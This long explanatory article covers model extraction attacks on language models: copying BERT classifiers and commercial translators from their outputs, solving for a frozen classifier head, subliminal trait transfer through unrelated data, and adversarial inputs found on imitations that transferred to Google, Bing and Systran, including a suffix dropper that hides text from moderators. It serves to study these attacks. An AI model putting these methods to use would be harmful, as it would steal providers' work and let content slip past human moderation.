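| Victim | Copy | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

Copies that started from BERT-large were better whichever victim they learned from, but starting from the same model as the victim also helped. A BERT-base copy learned more from a BERT-base victim than from a BERT-large one, although BERT-large is normally the better model. This may be because the two networks started from the same weights, or because a small network's answers are easier for another small network to imitate.

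The XLNet result shows that a copier does not need to match the victim's network, and so does not need to find out which one a company used. XLNet-large differs from BERT-large in both design and pretrained weights, yet as a copy of a BERT-large victim it scored 89.2 F1 with WIKI queries, 3.1 points more than a BERT-large copy did. Krishna and colleagues conclude that a copier should choose the strongest encoder available and treat matching the victim as a secondary concern.

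### Solving for the last layer

If a company left the public encoder unchanged and trained only the classification head, everything private would be in one small layer. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) showed that a copier could calculate this layer without training anything.

The encoder turns a text into a vector y of H numbers. For BERT-base, H is 768. For each class i, the head has H weights, written aᵢ, and one bias bᵢ, which together give the score

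zᵢ = aᵢ · y + bᵢ.

The service converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(zᵢ) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Taking the logarithm gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ) ).

The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when the copier subtracts one log-probability from another:

log pᵢ − log p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁) · y + (bᵢ − b₁).

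The copier knows the left side from the service's reply and gets y by running the public encoder on the same text. For each class after the first, that leaves H unknown weight differences and one unknown bias difference. Each query adds one equation, so H + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

A case with two dimensions and two classes shows the whole method. The left side of the equation is then the log-odds of the positive class, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the negative class.

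| Vector y | Probability of positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.550 | 0.2 |

At (0, 0) the weights have no effect, so the log-odds there equal the bias, −0.5. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises the log-odds by 2.0, which is the first weight, and moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) raises them by 0.7, which is the second. For a text with the vector (1, 1), the copier can predict log-odds of −0.5 + 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.2, or a probability of 0.900, without sending the text to the service.

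Real texts do not produce such tidy vectors, and the copier cannot easily write a text that has a chosen vector. But any three vectors that do not lie on one line would work in this example. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that vectors drawn at random from a cube are independent with probability 1. Because rounding errors can make an exact solution inaccurate, they collect extra equations and find the weights that best fit all of them.

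The extracted model gives the same output as the victim for every text, so it is functionally equivalent to the victim, unlike the copies in the 2019 study. Its weights may still differ from the victim's, because adding the same numbers to the weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For a frozen encoder, this fully explains why nonsense text can be used to train a working model, because the equation holds for any text. A string of random words has a vector like any other, and the victim's reply to it contains as much information about the head as its reply to a film review. The calculation does need probabilities, because a hard label shows only whether the log-odds are above or below zero, which gives an inequality instead of an equation.

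The experiments matched the theory. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied a frozen BERT-base sentiment classifier with 769 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input. BERT-small, which has vectors of 512 numbers, took 513 queries. For MNLI, they used twice as many queries as the vector has numbers (1,536 for BERT-base and 1,024 for BERT-small) and again reached full agreement.

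### What happened when the encoder changed

The victim models with frozen encoders performed poorly. The BERT-base version classified 75% of SST-2 sentences correctly but only 43% of MNLI pairs, not far above guessing. With fine-tuned encoders, the victims reached 91% and 83%. Training the head for only three passes at a low learning rate may have contributed to the weak results, but a company would still have had good reason to fine-tune the whole network.

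The calculation fails when the victim's encoder has been fine-tuned, because the copier no longer knows y. The public encoder's vectors only approximate y, and the approximation gets worse as fine-tuning moves the victim's encoder further from its starting point. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used this approximation, agreement fell to 83% on SST-2 with 1,821 queries and to 44% on MNLI with 3,456.

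The kind of query now mattered too. A copy of the fine-tuned sentiment model made with 1,536 random-text queries agreed with its victim on 90% of new random text but only 63% of real sentences. Using real sentences as queries raised agreement on real sentences to 81%. The SQuAD copies of 2019 did the opposite, matching their victims much better on real questions than on new nonsense. A calculated head can make up for the changes in the encoder only on texts like the ones used to calculate it. Training also adjusts the copy's encoder, and the algebra does not explain why training on answers to nonsense adjusts it in ways that help with real text.

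Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues stress that their method needs far fewer queries than the 67,349 Krishna and colleagues used for SST-2. But they also trained copies in the ordinary way, and those results cast doubt on this advantage for fine-tuned models. With 1,536 WIKI queries, a trained BERT-base copy agreed with its SST-2 victim 91.6% of the time, although this was not the same victim. On MNLI, 1,536 queries were too few for training as well, and no copy scored above 38% with any of the six kinds of encoder.

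A hybrid attack combines the two methods. The copier first trains a copy, then uses its encoder to estimate the victim's vectors and calculates a new head from the replies already collected, which takes no further queries. With a query budget of a tenth of the training set, this improved accuracy for 16 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, left one unchanged and made one slightly worse. The largest gain was three points, for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, whose accuracy on MNLI rose from 61.3% to 64.3%, still far below the victim's 81.2%. With the smallest budgets, the hybrid attack made more copies worse than better.

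These experiments also show that a pretrained encoder does not guarantee a good copy. With 39,270 WIKI queries on MNLI, copies based on five of the six encoders scored between 61% and 71%. The copy based on ALBERT, a relative of BERT, reached only 41%, even though its victim used the same encoder and scored 85%.

### A similar pattern in text generators

Large language models, which generate text instead of choosing a label, also have a linear structure that connects their responses to sensible and nonsensical text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) made tables with one row for each prompt. Each row recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to the next word when the prompt was followed by each of many possible continuations. The tables had approximately low rank, so each row was close to a weighted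 sum of a limited number of basic patterns. This was true of a range of models but not of an untrained one, and the structure appeared early in pretraining.

They then made nonsense prompts by shuffling words, and expressed a real prompt as a weighted sum of the nonsense ones. With those weights, they could generate a continuation of the real prompt while running the model only on nonsense. For OLMo-1b, a small public model, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of a version from partway through its training. They still needed the model's outputs for the real prompt to find the weights, so they had not copied its behavior from nonsense alone.

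A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), gave an efficient algorithm that provably learns any model with approximately this structure from its scores. Other researchers have used the linear form of a model's final step to recover a layer from production language models. Neither paper by Golowich and colleagues tested fine-tuned classifiers, so they support the explanation of the BERT results only by analogy. But they do show that a trained network's responses to gibberish can be closely tied to its responses to ordinary text.

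### Learning from unrelated data

Another explanation is that a BERT victim and its BERT copy start with the same weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which appeared to require this kind of shared origin. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned the same base model on the lists, and the resulting student also preferred owls.

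A similar effect appeared in a small network for handwritten digits, in an experiment closer to the copying of BERT. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that played no part in its training. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student then classified more than 50% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

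Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and its central idea takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how much each output changes with each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To see whether this is toward the teacher, take its product with Δ:

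Δ · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = |J(x)Δ|².

A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student against the direction of the teacher's training. This holds even if x is meaningless. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a related calculation to explain why noise worked better than real images in the digit experiment. Noise affects all parts of the network, while structured images may affect only a few directions, which may have little to do with the task.

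This argument might apply to BERT. Fine-tuning moves the victim away from the published weights, and training the copy on the victim's replies, even to gibberish, would move it in roughly the same direction. The argument does not carry over exactly, because the victim's head and the copy's head start from different random values. If shared starting weights are the main reason nonsense works, a copy that starts from different weights should do much worse.

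Subliminal learning mostly fails between models from different families. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same for letter counting in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and collected 11,000 of its answers to general instructions, leaving out any that mentioned counting or spelling. A student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting after training on these answers. A Nemotron model scored 9.5% after the same training, against 9.3% for a control student, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

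Later work suggests that shared starting weights still matter but are not strictly required. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share them because the signal depends on accidental structure in the network, unrelated to meaning. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, detected transfer between small language models that shared neither starting weights nor the order of their training data. Among students trained on the teacher's number lists, 97% of those that came from the same model as the teacher preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points within that 97%. When both starting weights and data order differed, 19% exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points within that group. When students learned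 from the teacher's full probabilities instead, those from the same model had no consistent advantage.

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's and student's hidden layers did not have to match in the digit experiment. Students could start with different random hidden layers, or even have a different design, provided that their output layers matched the teacher's and there were enough extra outputs. But if the student's digit-classifying layer started from random values, accuracy stayed at chance, because training on noise never adjusted that layer. Copying a BERT model avoids this problem because the victim's answers train the copy's classification head directly.

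The effect also depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Their result now seems to be due to the training settings they used. Lawrence Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, produced the effect with both methods, and Tang and colleagues also observed it when adjusting all the weights.

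XLNet is the most useful test of whether shared weights explain the copying of BERT, because it did not start from BERT's weights and learned from the victim's chosen answers without their probabilities. Changing the base model under similar conditions made transfer weak or undetectable in the number-list experiments, but switching from BERT-large to XLNet-large improved the copy in the SQuAD experiment.

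The likely reason is that every example in the BERT study contained the victim's answer to the task itself, even though the input was nonsense, whereas a list of numbers contains no answer to a question about favorite animals. A network that has already learned a good deal about language can use the victim's answers whether or not the two models are related.

The better match between BERT-base victims and BERT-base copies suggests that shared weights may still have helped a little. Researchers could test this by copying a BERT victim twice, starting once from the same published encoder and once from an encoder with the same design, size and pretraining text but a different random start. Krishna and colleagues did not include that comparison.

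## How were the translators of Google, Bing and Systran imitated?

Unlike Krishna and colleagues, who copied only models they owned, Wallace and colleagues copied translation services that companies offered to the public. They first practiced on translators they had trained themselves, then sent millions of sentences to the live services. They released their results on April 30, 2020, and presented them that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

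The queries were real sentences rather than random words. Such text is easy to find because the copier needs it in only one language, and the service translates it. The imitation models started from random weights instead of a pretrained encoder. QANet had already learned from a victim model's answers to real questions without a pretrained encoder, and the translation experiments showed that far larger networks can do the same.

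### Learning from a single translation

A translation service returns one sentence, without the probabilities behind it. This hardly hinders imitation, for a reason that Kim and Rush (2016) had worked out in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* while trying to shrink their own translation models.

A translation model writes one word at a time. Given the source sentence x and the words written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The probability of a whole translation y, made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, is the product

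p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Ideally, a student model would match the probability q that the teacher gives to every possible translation. Its loss would then be

−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over every sentence that anyone could write in the target language. Nobody can compute that. Kim and Rush therefore pretended that the teacher puts all its probability on ŷ, the best translation it can find, which leaves a single term:

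−log p(ŷ | x) = −log p(ŷ₁ | x) − log p(ŷ₂ | x, ŷ₁) − …

The teacher model generates its translation ŷ by beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partial translations as it adds each word. A commercial service returns ŷ to its users, so an outsider can train a model with the same loss as the engineers who own the teacher.

Suppose the service translates "Thank you very much" as "Vielen Dank". If the copy gives "Vielen" a probability of 0.6 and "Dank" a probability of 0.9 after "Vielen", it gives the whole translation a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The loss is −log 0.54, or about 0.62. Training pushes both probabilities toward 1.

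Each word of a translation system's reply serves as a separate hard label. A sentiment classifier's hard label is one of two answers, while each piece of the English–German imitation models' output came from a vocabulary of 32,768 words and word fragments. The English sentences averaged 143 characters, so one query supplied many labels and therefore much more training information than a query to a classifier could.

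Kim and Rush also measured how much the hidden probabilities would have helped. Their English–German teacher had 221 million parameters and scored 19.5 BLEU. A student with 84 million scored 17.6 when it learned from human translations. Adding the teacher's probabilities for each word of those translations raised the score by only 0.1, while training on the teacher's own translations raised it by 1.4, to 19.0. On a smaller Thai–English dataset, the probabilities helped slightly more than the translations did. Still, a provider that returns only finished translations already gives a copier most of what it needs.

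The student did not learn the probabilities the teacher assigns to different translations, so a copy made this way can produce much the same sentences as the original and still be a poor guide to the original's alternatives. On average, the teacher gave 1.3% of its probability to the translation it produced by taking the most likely word at each step, while the student trained on its output gave 16.9% to its own. The student also became worse at predicting human translations. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 8.2 to 22.7.

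### The trial run

An outsider does not know what kind of network a service uses or what data the network was trained on. To find out how much this matters, Wallace and colleagues trained German–English victim models on TED talk transcripts and copied them under different conditions.

The experiments used two kinds of network, a convolutional network and a Transformer, the design on which BERT is based. The queries were either the victim's own training sentences or three times as many sentences from the European Parliament. The paper calls the parliamentary sentences English, presumably by mistake, since the victims translated from German. All scores in the table are BLEU.

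| Model | Queries | TED talks | News | Inter-system BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer victim** | | 34.6 | 19.8 | |
| Transformer imitation | Victim's training sentences | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Transformer imitation | Parliament | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Convolutional imitation | Victim's training sentences | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Convolutional imitation | Parliament | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
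| **Convolutional victim** | | 34.3 | 19.2 | |
| Transformer imitation | Victim's training sentences | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

The imitation scored only 0.8 points below its victim on TED talks, even though it used a different kind of network and a different kind of text. On news, two imitations beat their victims by 0.1 points, too little to mean much. Xu, He and colleagues later set out to surpass their victims in *Beyond Model Extraction*.

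The last column needs a baseline because any two good translators will often choose the same words. Two Transformers trained on the same human translations, but from different random initial weights, had an inter-system BLEU of 62.1. All five imitations scored higher than this against their victims. The highest score is 69.7 in the results table but 70.5 in the paper's text.

The opposite happened with SQuAD, where a copy resembled its victim less than a second model trained on the same data as the victim did. Much of the difference is probably because the SQuAD copies learned from answers to nonsense, while the translation copies learned from the victim's output on real sentences.

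The weakest evidence of close copying came from the case most like a real attack, in which the imitation used a different kind of network from the original and none of its training sentences. This convolutional model, trained on parliamentary speeches, had an inter-system BLEU of 63.2, only 1.1 points above the baseline. The baseline was slightly too high for this comparison, because it came from a pair of Transformers, and two independent models of different kinds would probably have agreed less.

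### Why machine translations are easier to learn from

The Transformer trained on the victim's translations improved faster than the victim had when trained on human translations of the same sentences. The imitation trained on parliamentary speeches improved more slowly but nearly caught up.

The student probably learns faster from machine translations because machines translate more predictably than people do. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) gives the example of a sentence about the Austrian writer Josef Winkler, who was "writing from the heart" about the hardships of his childhood. The human translator used a German idiom about writing hardships off one's soul and reordered the sentence. The machine wrote "aus dem Herzen", literally "from the heart", and kept close to the English order. A student can learn the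 machine's version largely by matching words, but it has to know the idiom to learn the human's version.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the idea in a deliberately extreme setting. They trained an ordinary word-by-word translator on English sentences and their German, Spanish and French translations all at once, without specifying which language to use. The translator generally used one language for each sentence instead of mixing them.

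They measured the effect by calculating how uncertain the translation of an English word is, on average, in a given set of sentence pairs. The measure is the entropy

H = −Σ p(w | s) log p(w | s),

where s is the English word, w runs over its possible translations, and p(w | s) is how often each one occurs. A word that always has the same translation has an entropy of zero. The average was 3.67 for the human translations in all three languages together, and 3.30 when the researchers picked one of the three at random for each sentence. For the machine's translations it was 2.64, which was lower than for the human translations into any single language.

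The way a system chooses its output also affects how well a student model learns from it. In an English–German test, Zhou and colleagues trained the same student on several sets of translations from one teacher. The student scored 19.5 BLEU when the teacher used beam search and 6.6 when the teacher picked each word at random according to its probabilities. A commercial service tries to return its best translation because customers want it, which also makes its output good training material.

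These students wrote all the words of a sentence at once, which makes inconsistent training data especially harmful to them. The imitation models wrote word by word, so inconsistent data would have harmed them less. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly retrained a word-by-word model on its own translations, its score hardly changed. That fits the trial run, in which the imitation learned faster than its victim but finished 0.2 points behind it. Simpler data also has a drawback, because a student trained only on orderly translations may never learn the more complicated changes of word order that good German sometimes needs.

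### The live services

To imitate the English–German services, Wallace and colleagues had each one translate about 4.5 million sentences from the English half of WMT14, a public training set from a 2014 translation competition. They then trained a separate large Transformer on each service's translations.

Using a public training set was risky because a company might have trained its system on the same set, and the system might then have partly repeated the human translations it had seen. Wallace and colleagues argue that commercial systems are not allowed to use WMT data. They also compared each service's BLEU scores on the training and test sentences. The scores were about equal, whereas a system that had memorized the training set would have scored higher on it.

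For Nepali–English, the researchers imitated only Google's translator, because the other services either did not offer Nepali or translated it badly. They sent Google about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and about two million from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Languages | Test | Service | Original | Imitation | Inter-system BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | News | Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
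| | | Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
| | | Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |
| English–German | TED talks | Google | 32.0 | 31.1 | |
| | | Bing | 32.7 | 32.0 | |
| | | Systran | 32.0 | 31.4 | |
| Nepali–English | Wikipedia | Google | 22.1 | 22.0 | |

On news, the imitations scored at most half a point below the originals. On TED talks, which differ from the text used for the queries, they scored 0.6 to 0.9 points below.

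The three English–German imitations had the same design and were trained on the same English sentences, but each used a different service's German translations. The gap of 4.8 points between the imitations of Bing and Systran on news must therefore have come almost entirely from those translations. The gap between the two original services was 5.1 points.

Zhou and colleagues trained a Transformer of the same design on the human translations in WMT14 and tested it on the same news articles. Its results give a rough idea of what human translations would have achieved as training data.

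| Source of the German training sentences | BLEU on news |
|---|---|
| Human translators | 28.2 |
| Systran | 27.6 |
| Google | 31.5 |
| Bing | 32.4 |

Compared with training on the human translations, which were free to download, a copier gained about three points by training on Google's translations and four by training on Bing's, but lost slightly by training on Systran's. The gains probably came from what Google's and Bing's systems had learned from other data, which their German reflected. The greater simplicity of machine translations cannot explain the gains, because Systran's translations were also made by machine. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different training settings. Still, it contradicts Wallace and colleagues' statement that all the services and imitations outscored every public WMT14 model trained without back-translation, since Systran's service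 and its imitation both scored less than 28.2. (Back-translation creates extra training pairs by having a rough model translate ordinary text from the target language into the source language.)

The imitations also learned specific mistakes. One news sentence calls the photon an "extraordinarily banal boson". Systran translated "boson" as "Sohn", the German for "son", and turned the photon's role as a "messenger" of the electromagnetic force into "Botenstoff", which means a chemical messenger in the body. Its imitation made both mistakes. The imitations of Google and Bing made neither, although they were trained on the same English sentences. Bing and its imitation both left "Messenger" in English, and Google's imitation differed from the original only in two grammatical articles. Wallace and colleagues present this one sentence as an illustration, so it does not show how often the imitations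 repeated the original systems' errors.

### The Nepali result

The Nepali imitation came within 0.1 points of Google's score, but Wallace and colleagues exaggerate Google's lead over public research. They compare Google's 22.1 with the 15.1 they give for the best public system. The 15.1 comes from *The FLoRes Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the test. It was the paper's best score without Hindi, a related language with far more translated text. Using Hindi raised the score to 21.5, which reduces Google's lead from 7 points to 0.6.

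Copying was nevertheless a shortcut. Guzmán and colleagues had about 564,000 human-translated Nepali–English pairs, of which 495,000 came from software such as Ubuntu and 62,000 from the Bible. A model trained on these pairs alone scored 7.6. Adding about 1.5 million English–Hindi pairs and two rounds of back-translation raised the score to 21.5. The imitation scored 22.0 using plain Nepali text and Google's translations of it. Copying may therefore be most useful for languages with few human translations, provided that one company already has a good system.

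The choice of queries probably helped, because about half the test sentences came from the Nepali Wikipedia, which was also the source of 100,000 of the queries. Guzmán and colleagues had found that a mismatch between training and test text was a major reason for low scores. A copier can avoid this mismatch by sending the service the kind of text the copy will have to translate.

### What it cost

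Wallace and colleagues estimated what the English–German translations would cost someone who paid for them and someone who took them from a free web page. The English text contained 640,654,771 characters in 4,468,840 sentences.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google's API | 640,154,771 characters, after 500,000 free, at $20 per million | $12,803 |
| Microsoft's API | One subscription for up to a billion characters | $6,000 |
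| Free web page | 4,468,840 sentences at 5 seconds each, or 6,207 machine-hours, at $0.0016 per hour | About $10 |

Google's bill comes to slightly less than a third of a cent per sentence. The true cost would have been a little lower, because the researchers counted bytes and some characters take up more than one. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists the same rate today, charged by the character. Microsoft's subscription would have left more than 359 million characters unused.

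In the third method, a program enters each sentence on the free page and saves the result. The $10 covers renting the cheapest cloud computers Amazon then offered. One machine would have needed more than eight months, but 100 machines could have finished in under three days for the same price. Wallace and colleagues call these costs "frighteningly low". They estimate that companies spend up to millions of dollars on the data and engineering behind such a system.

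The $10 pays for collecting the translations for one English–German imitation but, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, not for training it. They trained theirs on specialized chips supplied by a Google research program and do not report what the computing would have cost. As a very rough indication, Google now charges $45 an hour to train a customer's own translation model, up to $300, and expects training to take 6 to 12 hours with one to ten million sentence pairs. That service probably starts from a model Google has already trained, so training one from random weights could cost considerably more.

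The estimate also assumes that nobody stops the program. Wallace and colleagues note that many public translation pages did not limit the number of queries. If a company had allowed each internet address 1,000 sentences a day, the 100 machines would have needed about 45 days with one address each. More machines or addresses would have reduced the time but might have attracted attention.

Paying customers face few practical limits. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of the Cloud Translation API*, Google sets no daily cap on characters but restricts the size and rate of requests. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn's *Character count and cost estimation for Azure Translate API*, Microsoft's standard tier allows 40 million characters an hour, enough to translate the whole set in about 16 hours.

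Their contracts were more restrictive. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2020), updated the day before the paper appeared, prohibited customers from using the translation service to build "any other machine translation engine" and from keeping translated text for that purpose. Microsoft's *Online Services Terms* from July 2020 prohibited using the output of its language services to train "a similar or competing product or service". So a rival who paid $12,803 or $6,000 for the translations would not have bought the right to sell a system trained on them. The contracts did not make copying technically harder, and a company would have had to discover a copy before it could enforce them. Wallace and colleagues deleted their data and imitation models after the experiments and reported their findings to the three companies.

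### What matching BLEU scores leave open

A model can match a service's BLEU score without being a copy of it. Google and Systran, which were separate products, both scored 32.0 on the TED talks but differed by 4.2 points on news.

Inter-system BLEU is better evidence, but here it has no proper baseline. The 62.1 for independently trained models came from the trial run, which used smaller models, different texts and the opposite translation direction. Wallace and colleagues do not report how closely Google's translations resembled Bing's, or those of an independent model trained on WMT14. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of Google's 65.6 came from copying and how much from the similarity between good systems' translations.

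BLEU also gives little weight to some serious errors. A translation that changes one number in a long sentence, or leaves out "not", still matches most of the reference translation. An imitation could therefore make more such errors than the original and get almost the same score. Wallace and colleagues did not ask human translators to compare the two.

The scores cover news, TED talks and Wikipedia. The imitations' losses were slightly larger on TED talks, which suggests that they might fall further behind on contracts or medical records. The researchers imitated only two language directions. A rival would have to collect queries and train again for others, then repeat the work to keep up as the services improved.

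Wallace and colleagues tested whether the imitations fail on the same inputs as the originals, which is the important question for an attacker. They searched for inputs that made the imitations fail and sent them to the live services.

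## How were copies used to make the originals fail?

A single wrong word in a translation can have serious consequences. Wallace and colleagues mention an Arabic Facebook post meaning "good morning" that was mistranslated as "attack them", which led to an arrest. In 2019, Google drew criticism for translating "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. People found these errors by chance, but an attacker can use an imitation model to search for others systematically.

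An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model makes an error. It transfers if it also causes an error in a model that wasn't used to find it. All of Wallace and colleagues' attacks on the live services targeted English–German translation.

### What the copy reveals

Suppose an attacker wants to spoil a translation by replacing one token (a word or word fragment) in a 20-token sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, there are about 655,000 possible replacements. Sending them all to Google, at 100 characters per sentence, would cost about $1,300. Most of the replies would also be uninformative. If a replacement raises the probability of a wrong word from 1% to 30%, the translation may stay the same, and the attacker cannot tell that the replacement helped.

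Someone who has the model's weights can calculate which replacements look promising. The API hides the original's weights, but the attacker has the imitation's.

The attacker first chooses an adversarial loss, L_adv, which gets smaller as the desired error becomes more likely. Inside the network, each token is a vector called its embedding. Write eᵢ for the embedding of the token at position i. The gradient ∇L_adv, taken with respect to eᵢ, shows how quickly the loss changes as each number in that vector changes. Replacing eᵢ with another embedding e′ therefore changes the loss by about

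(e′ − eᵢ)ᵀ ∇L_adv,

where ᵀ means that the attacker multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line around the current token. Since eᵢ is the same for every candidate, it can be left out. The best replacement is then

argmin e′ᵀ ∇L_adv, over all e′ in V,

where V is the vocabulary and argmin picks the token that gives the lowest result.

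Here is an invented case with two numbers per embedding. The current token is (1, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1).

| Replacement | Embedding | e′ᵀ ∇L_adv | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −1 | −2 | −1.1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −2 | −3 | +0.2 |

The rule picks C, but C is farthest from the current token, where the straight line is least reliable, and switching to it raises the loss. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested the 50 most promising tokens at each position on the imitation and kept the replacement with the lowest actual loss. They report that trying at least ten was critical. They repeated the search on the altered sentence until the attack succeeded.

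Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, had used a very similar rule on translation models they had trained themselves. With an imitation, an attacker can use the method against a service whose weights are secret, without querying that service during the search.

### Four ways to spoil a translation

Wallace and colleagues used the rule for four attacks, each with its own loss function. They picked the sentences for the published examples by hand, and all of these examples worked on the live services in April 2020.

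A targeted flip edits the input so that one chosen word of the translation changes into another. The loss is the cross-entropy of the wrong word at the position of the right one. Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" into German. When the researchers changed 100 to 102, the translation gave the temperature as 22°C (72°F).

The second attack, malicious nonsense, starts with a threat and garbles it repeatedly, stopping just before the translation changes. The search uses the cross-entropy of the original translation as its loss. Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into German meaning "I will bomb the country".

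The other two attacks append a phrase meant to work on any sentence. To find one, Wallace and colleagues added seven random tokens to the end of each sentence in a batch, averaged the gradients over the batch and used the result to improve the tokens step by step.

One such phrase, the universal trigger, is meant to make the translation differ as much as possible from the original translation, so its loss is the negative of the cross-entropy. For Systran, the search found the German word "Siehe" ("see") repeated seven times. When a string of these was added to the end of a sentence about machine translation being superhuman, Systran produced German about manuscripts coming to the foreground.

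The suffix dropper does the reverse. It is a phrase that leaves the translation of the text before it unchanged but makes the system omit the phrase itself and everything after it. Bing translated a sentence about Apple's share price but omitted the jumbled phrase that followed, which began "kostenfrei übrigens categories", and the words after that, "the revolution begins at 6pm". Someone could use this to hide a message from a moderator who reads only the translation.

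### How often the attacks reached the live services

Wallace and colleagues tested the first two attacks on 200 news sentences whose translations contained a word with a German antonym. The targeted flip had to turn that word into its antonym. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Attack | Service | Tokens changed | Worked on the imitation | Transferred to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
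| Targeted flip | Google | 10.1 | 87.5 | 22.0 |
| | Bing | 10.7 | 79.5 | 12.0 |
| | Systran | 13.3 | 77.0 | 23.0 |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 34.3 | 88.0 | 17.5 |
| | Bing | 29.2 | 90.5 | 14.5 |
| | Systran | 37.4 | 91.0 | 11.0 |

Most attacks that fooled an imitation failed on the original. This made the method unreliable for an attacker who needed to make the original get one particular sentence wrong, but an attacker looking for any embarrassing error could prepare hundreds of candidates on the imitation and send them all to the original.

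The paper defines the transfer rate as a share of the attacks that had worked on the imitation, but five of the six rates correspond to a whole number of sentences only if they are shares of all 200 sentences. By the paper's definition, between 10% and 19% of the sentences led to a working attack on the live service. If the rates are shares of all 200, the range is 11% to 23%.

An attack might also transfer simply because translators share weaknesses. To test this, Wallace and colleagues attacked a Transformer of the same design trained on the human translations in WMT14. Its English training sentences were the same as the imitations', so the main difference was the source of the German. These attacks worked on Google 8.8% of the time. The paper does not state which attack this was, but it describes the rate as about half the imitation's, which fits the imitation's 17.5% rate for the nonsense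 attack. Training on Google's output therefore seems to have roughly doubled the success rate.

The advantage was larger in the trial run, where the researchers owned both models. Nonsense attacks transferred from an imitation to its victim 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two Transformers trained on separate halves of the data. The imitation had the same design as its victim and used the victim's training sentences. An outsider attacking Google could not arrange those conditions.

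Wallace and colleagues tested each universal attack on one service. They measured the trigger's effect by the BLEU score between Systran's translations with and without the added phrase. With "Siehe" repeated seven times, the score was 5.46, so almost nothing of the original translation remained. Two strings of seven random tokens gave 62.2 and 58.8. Unusual text at the end of a sentence therefore disturbs the translation somewhat, but the chosen phrase disturbed it far more.

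The test of the suffix dropper combined ten harmless openings with ten endings such as "the secret code is HX532". In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing either left out both the attack phrase and the ending or replaced them with punctuation. There is no comparison with random phrases for this attack.

### Telling the companies

Wallace and colleagues sent the three companies their findings along with a proposed defense. They published the attack code but deleted the imitations. They write that they made the attacks "somewhat ludicrous" to avoid exposing failures that matter in real use.

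The paper records no reply from the companies. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the attack and describes it as successful on the Google and Systran websites. That description omits Bing, although the researchers measured the dropped text on that service.

### Distracting a question-answering model

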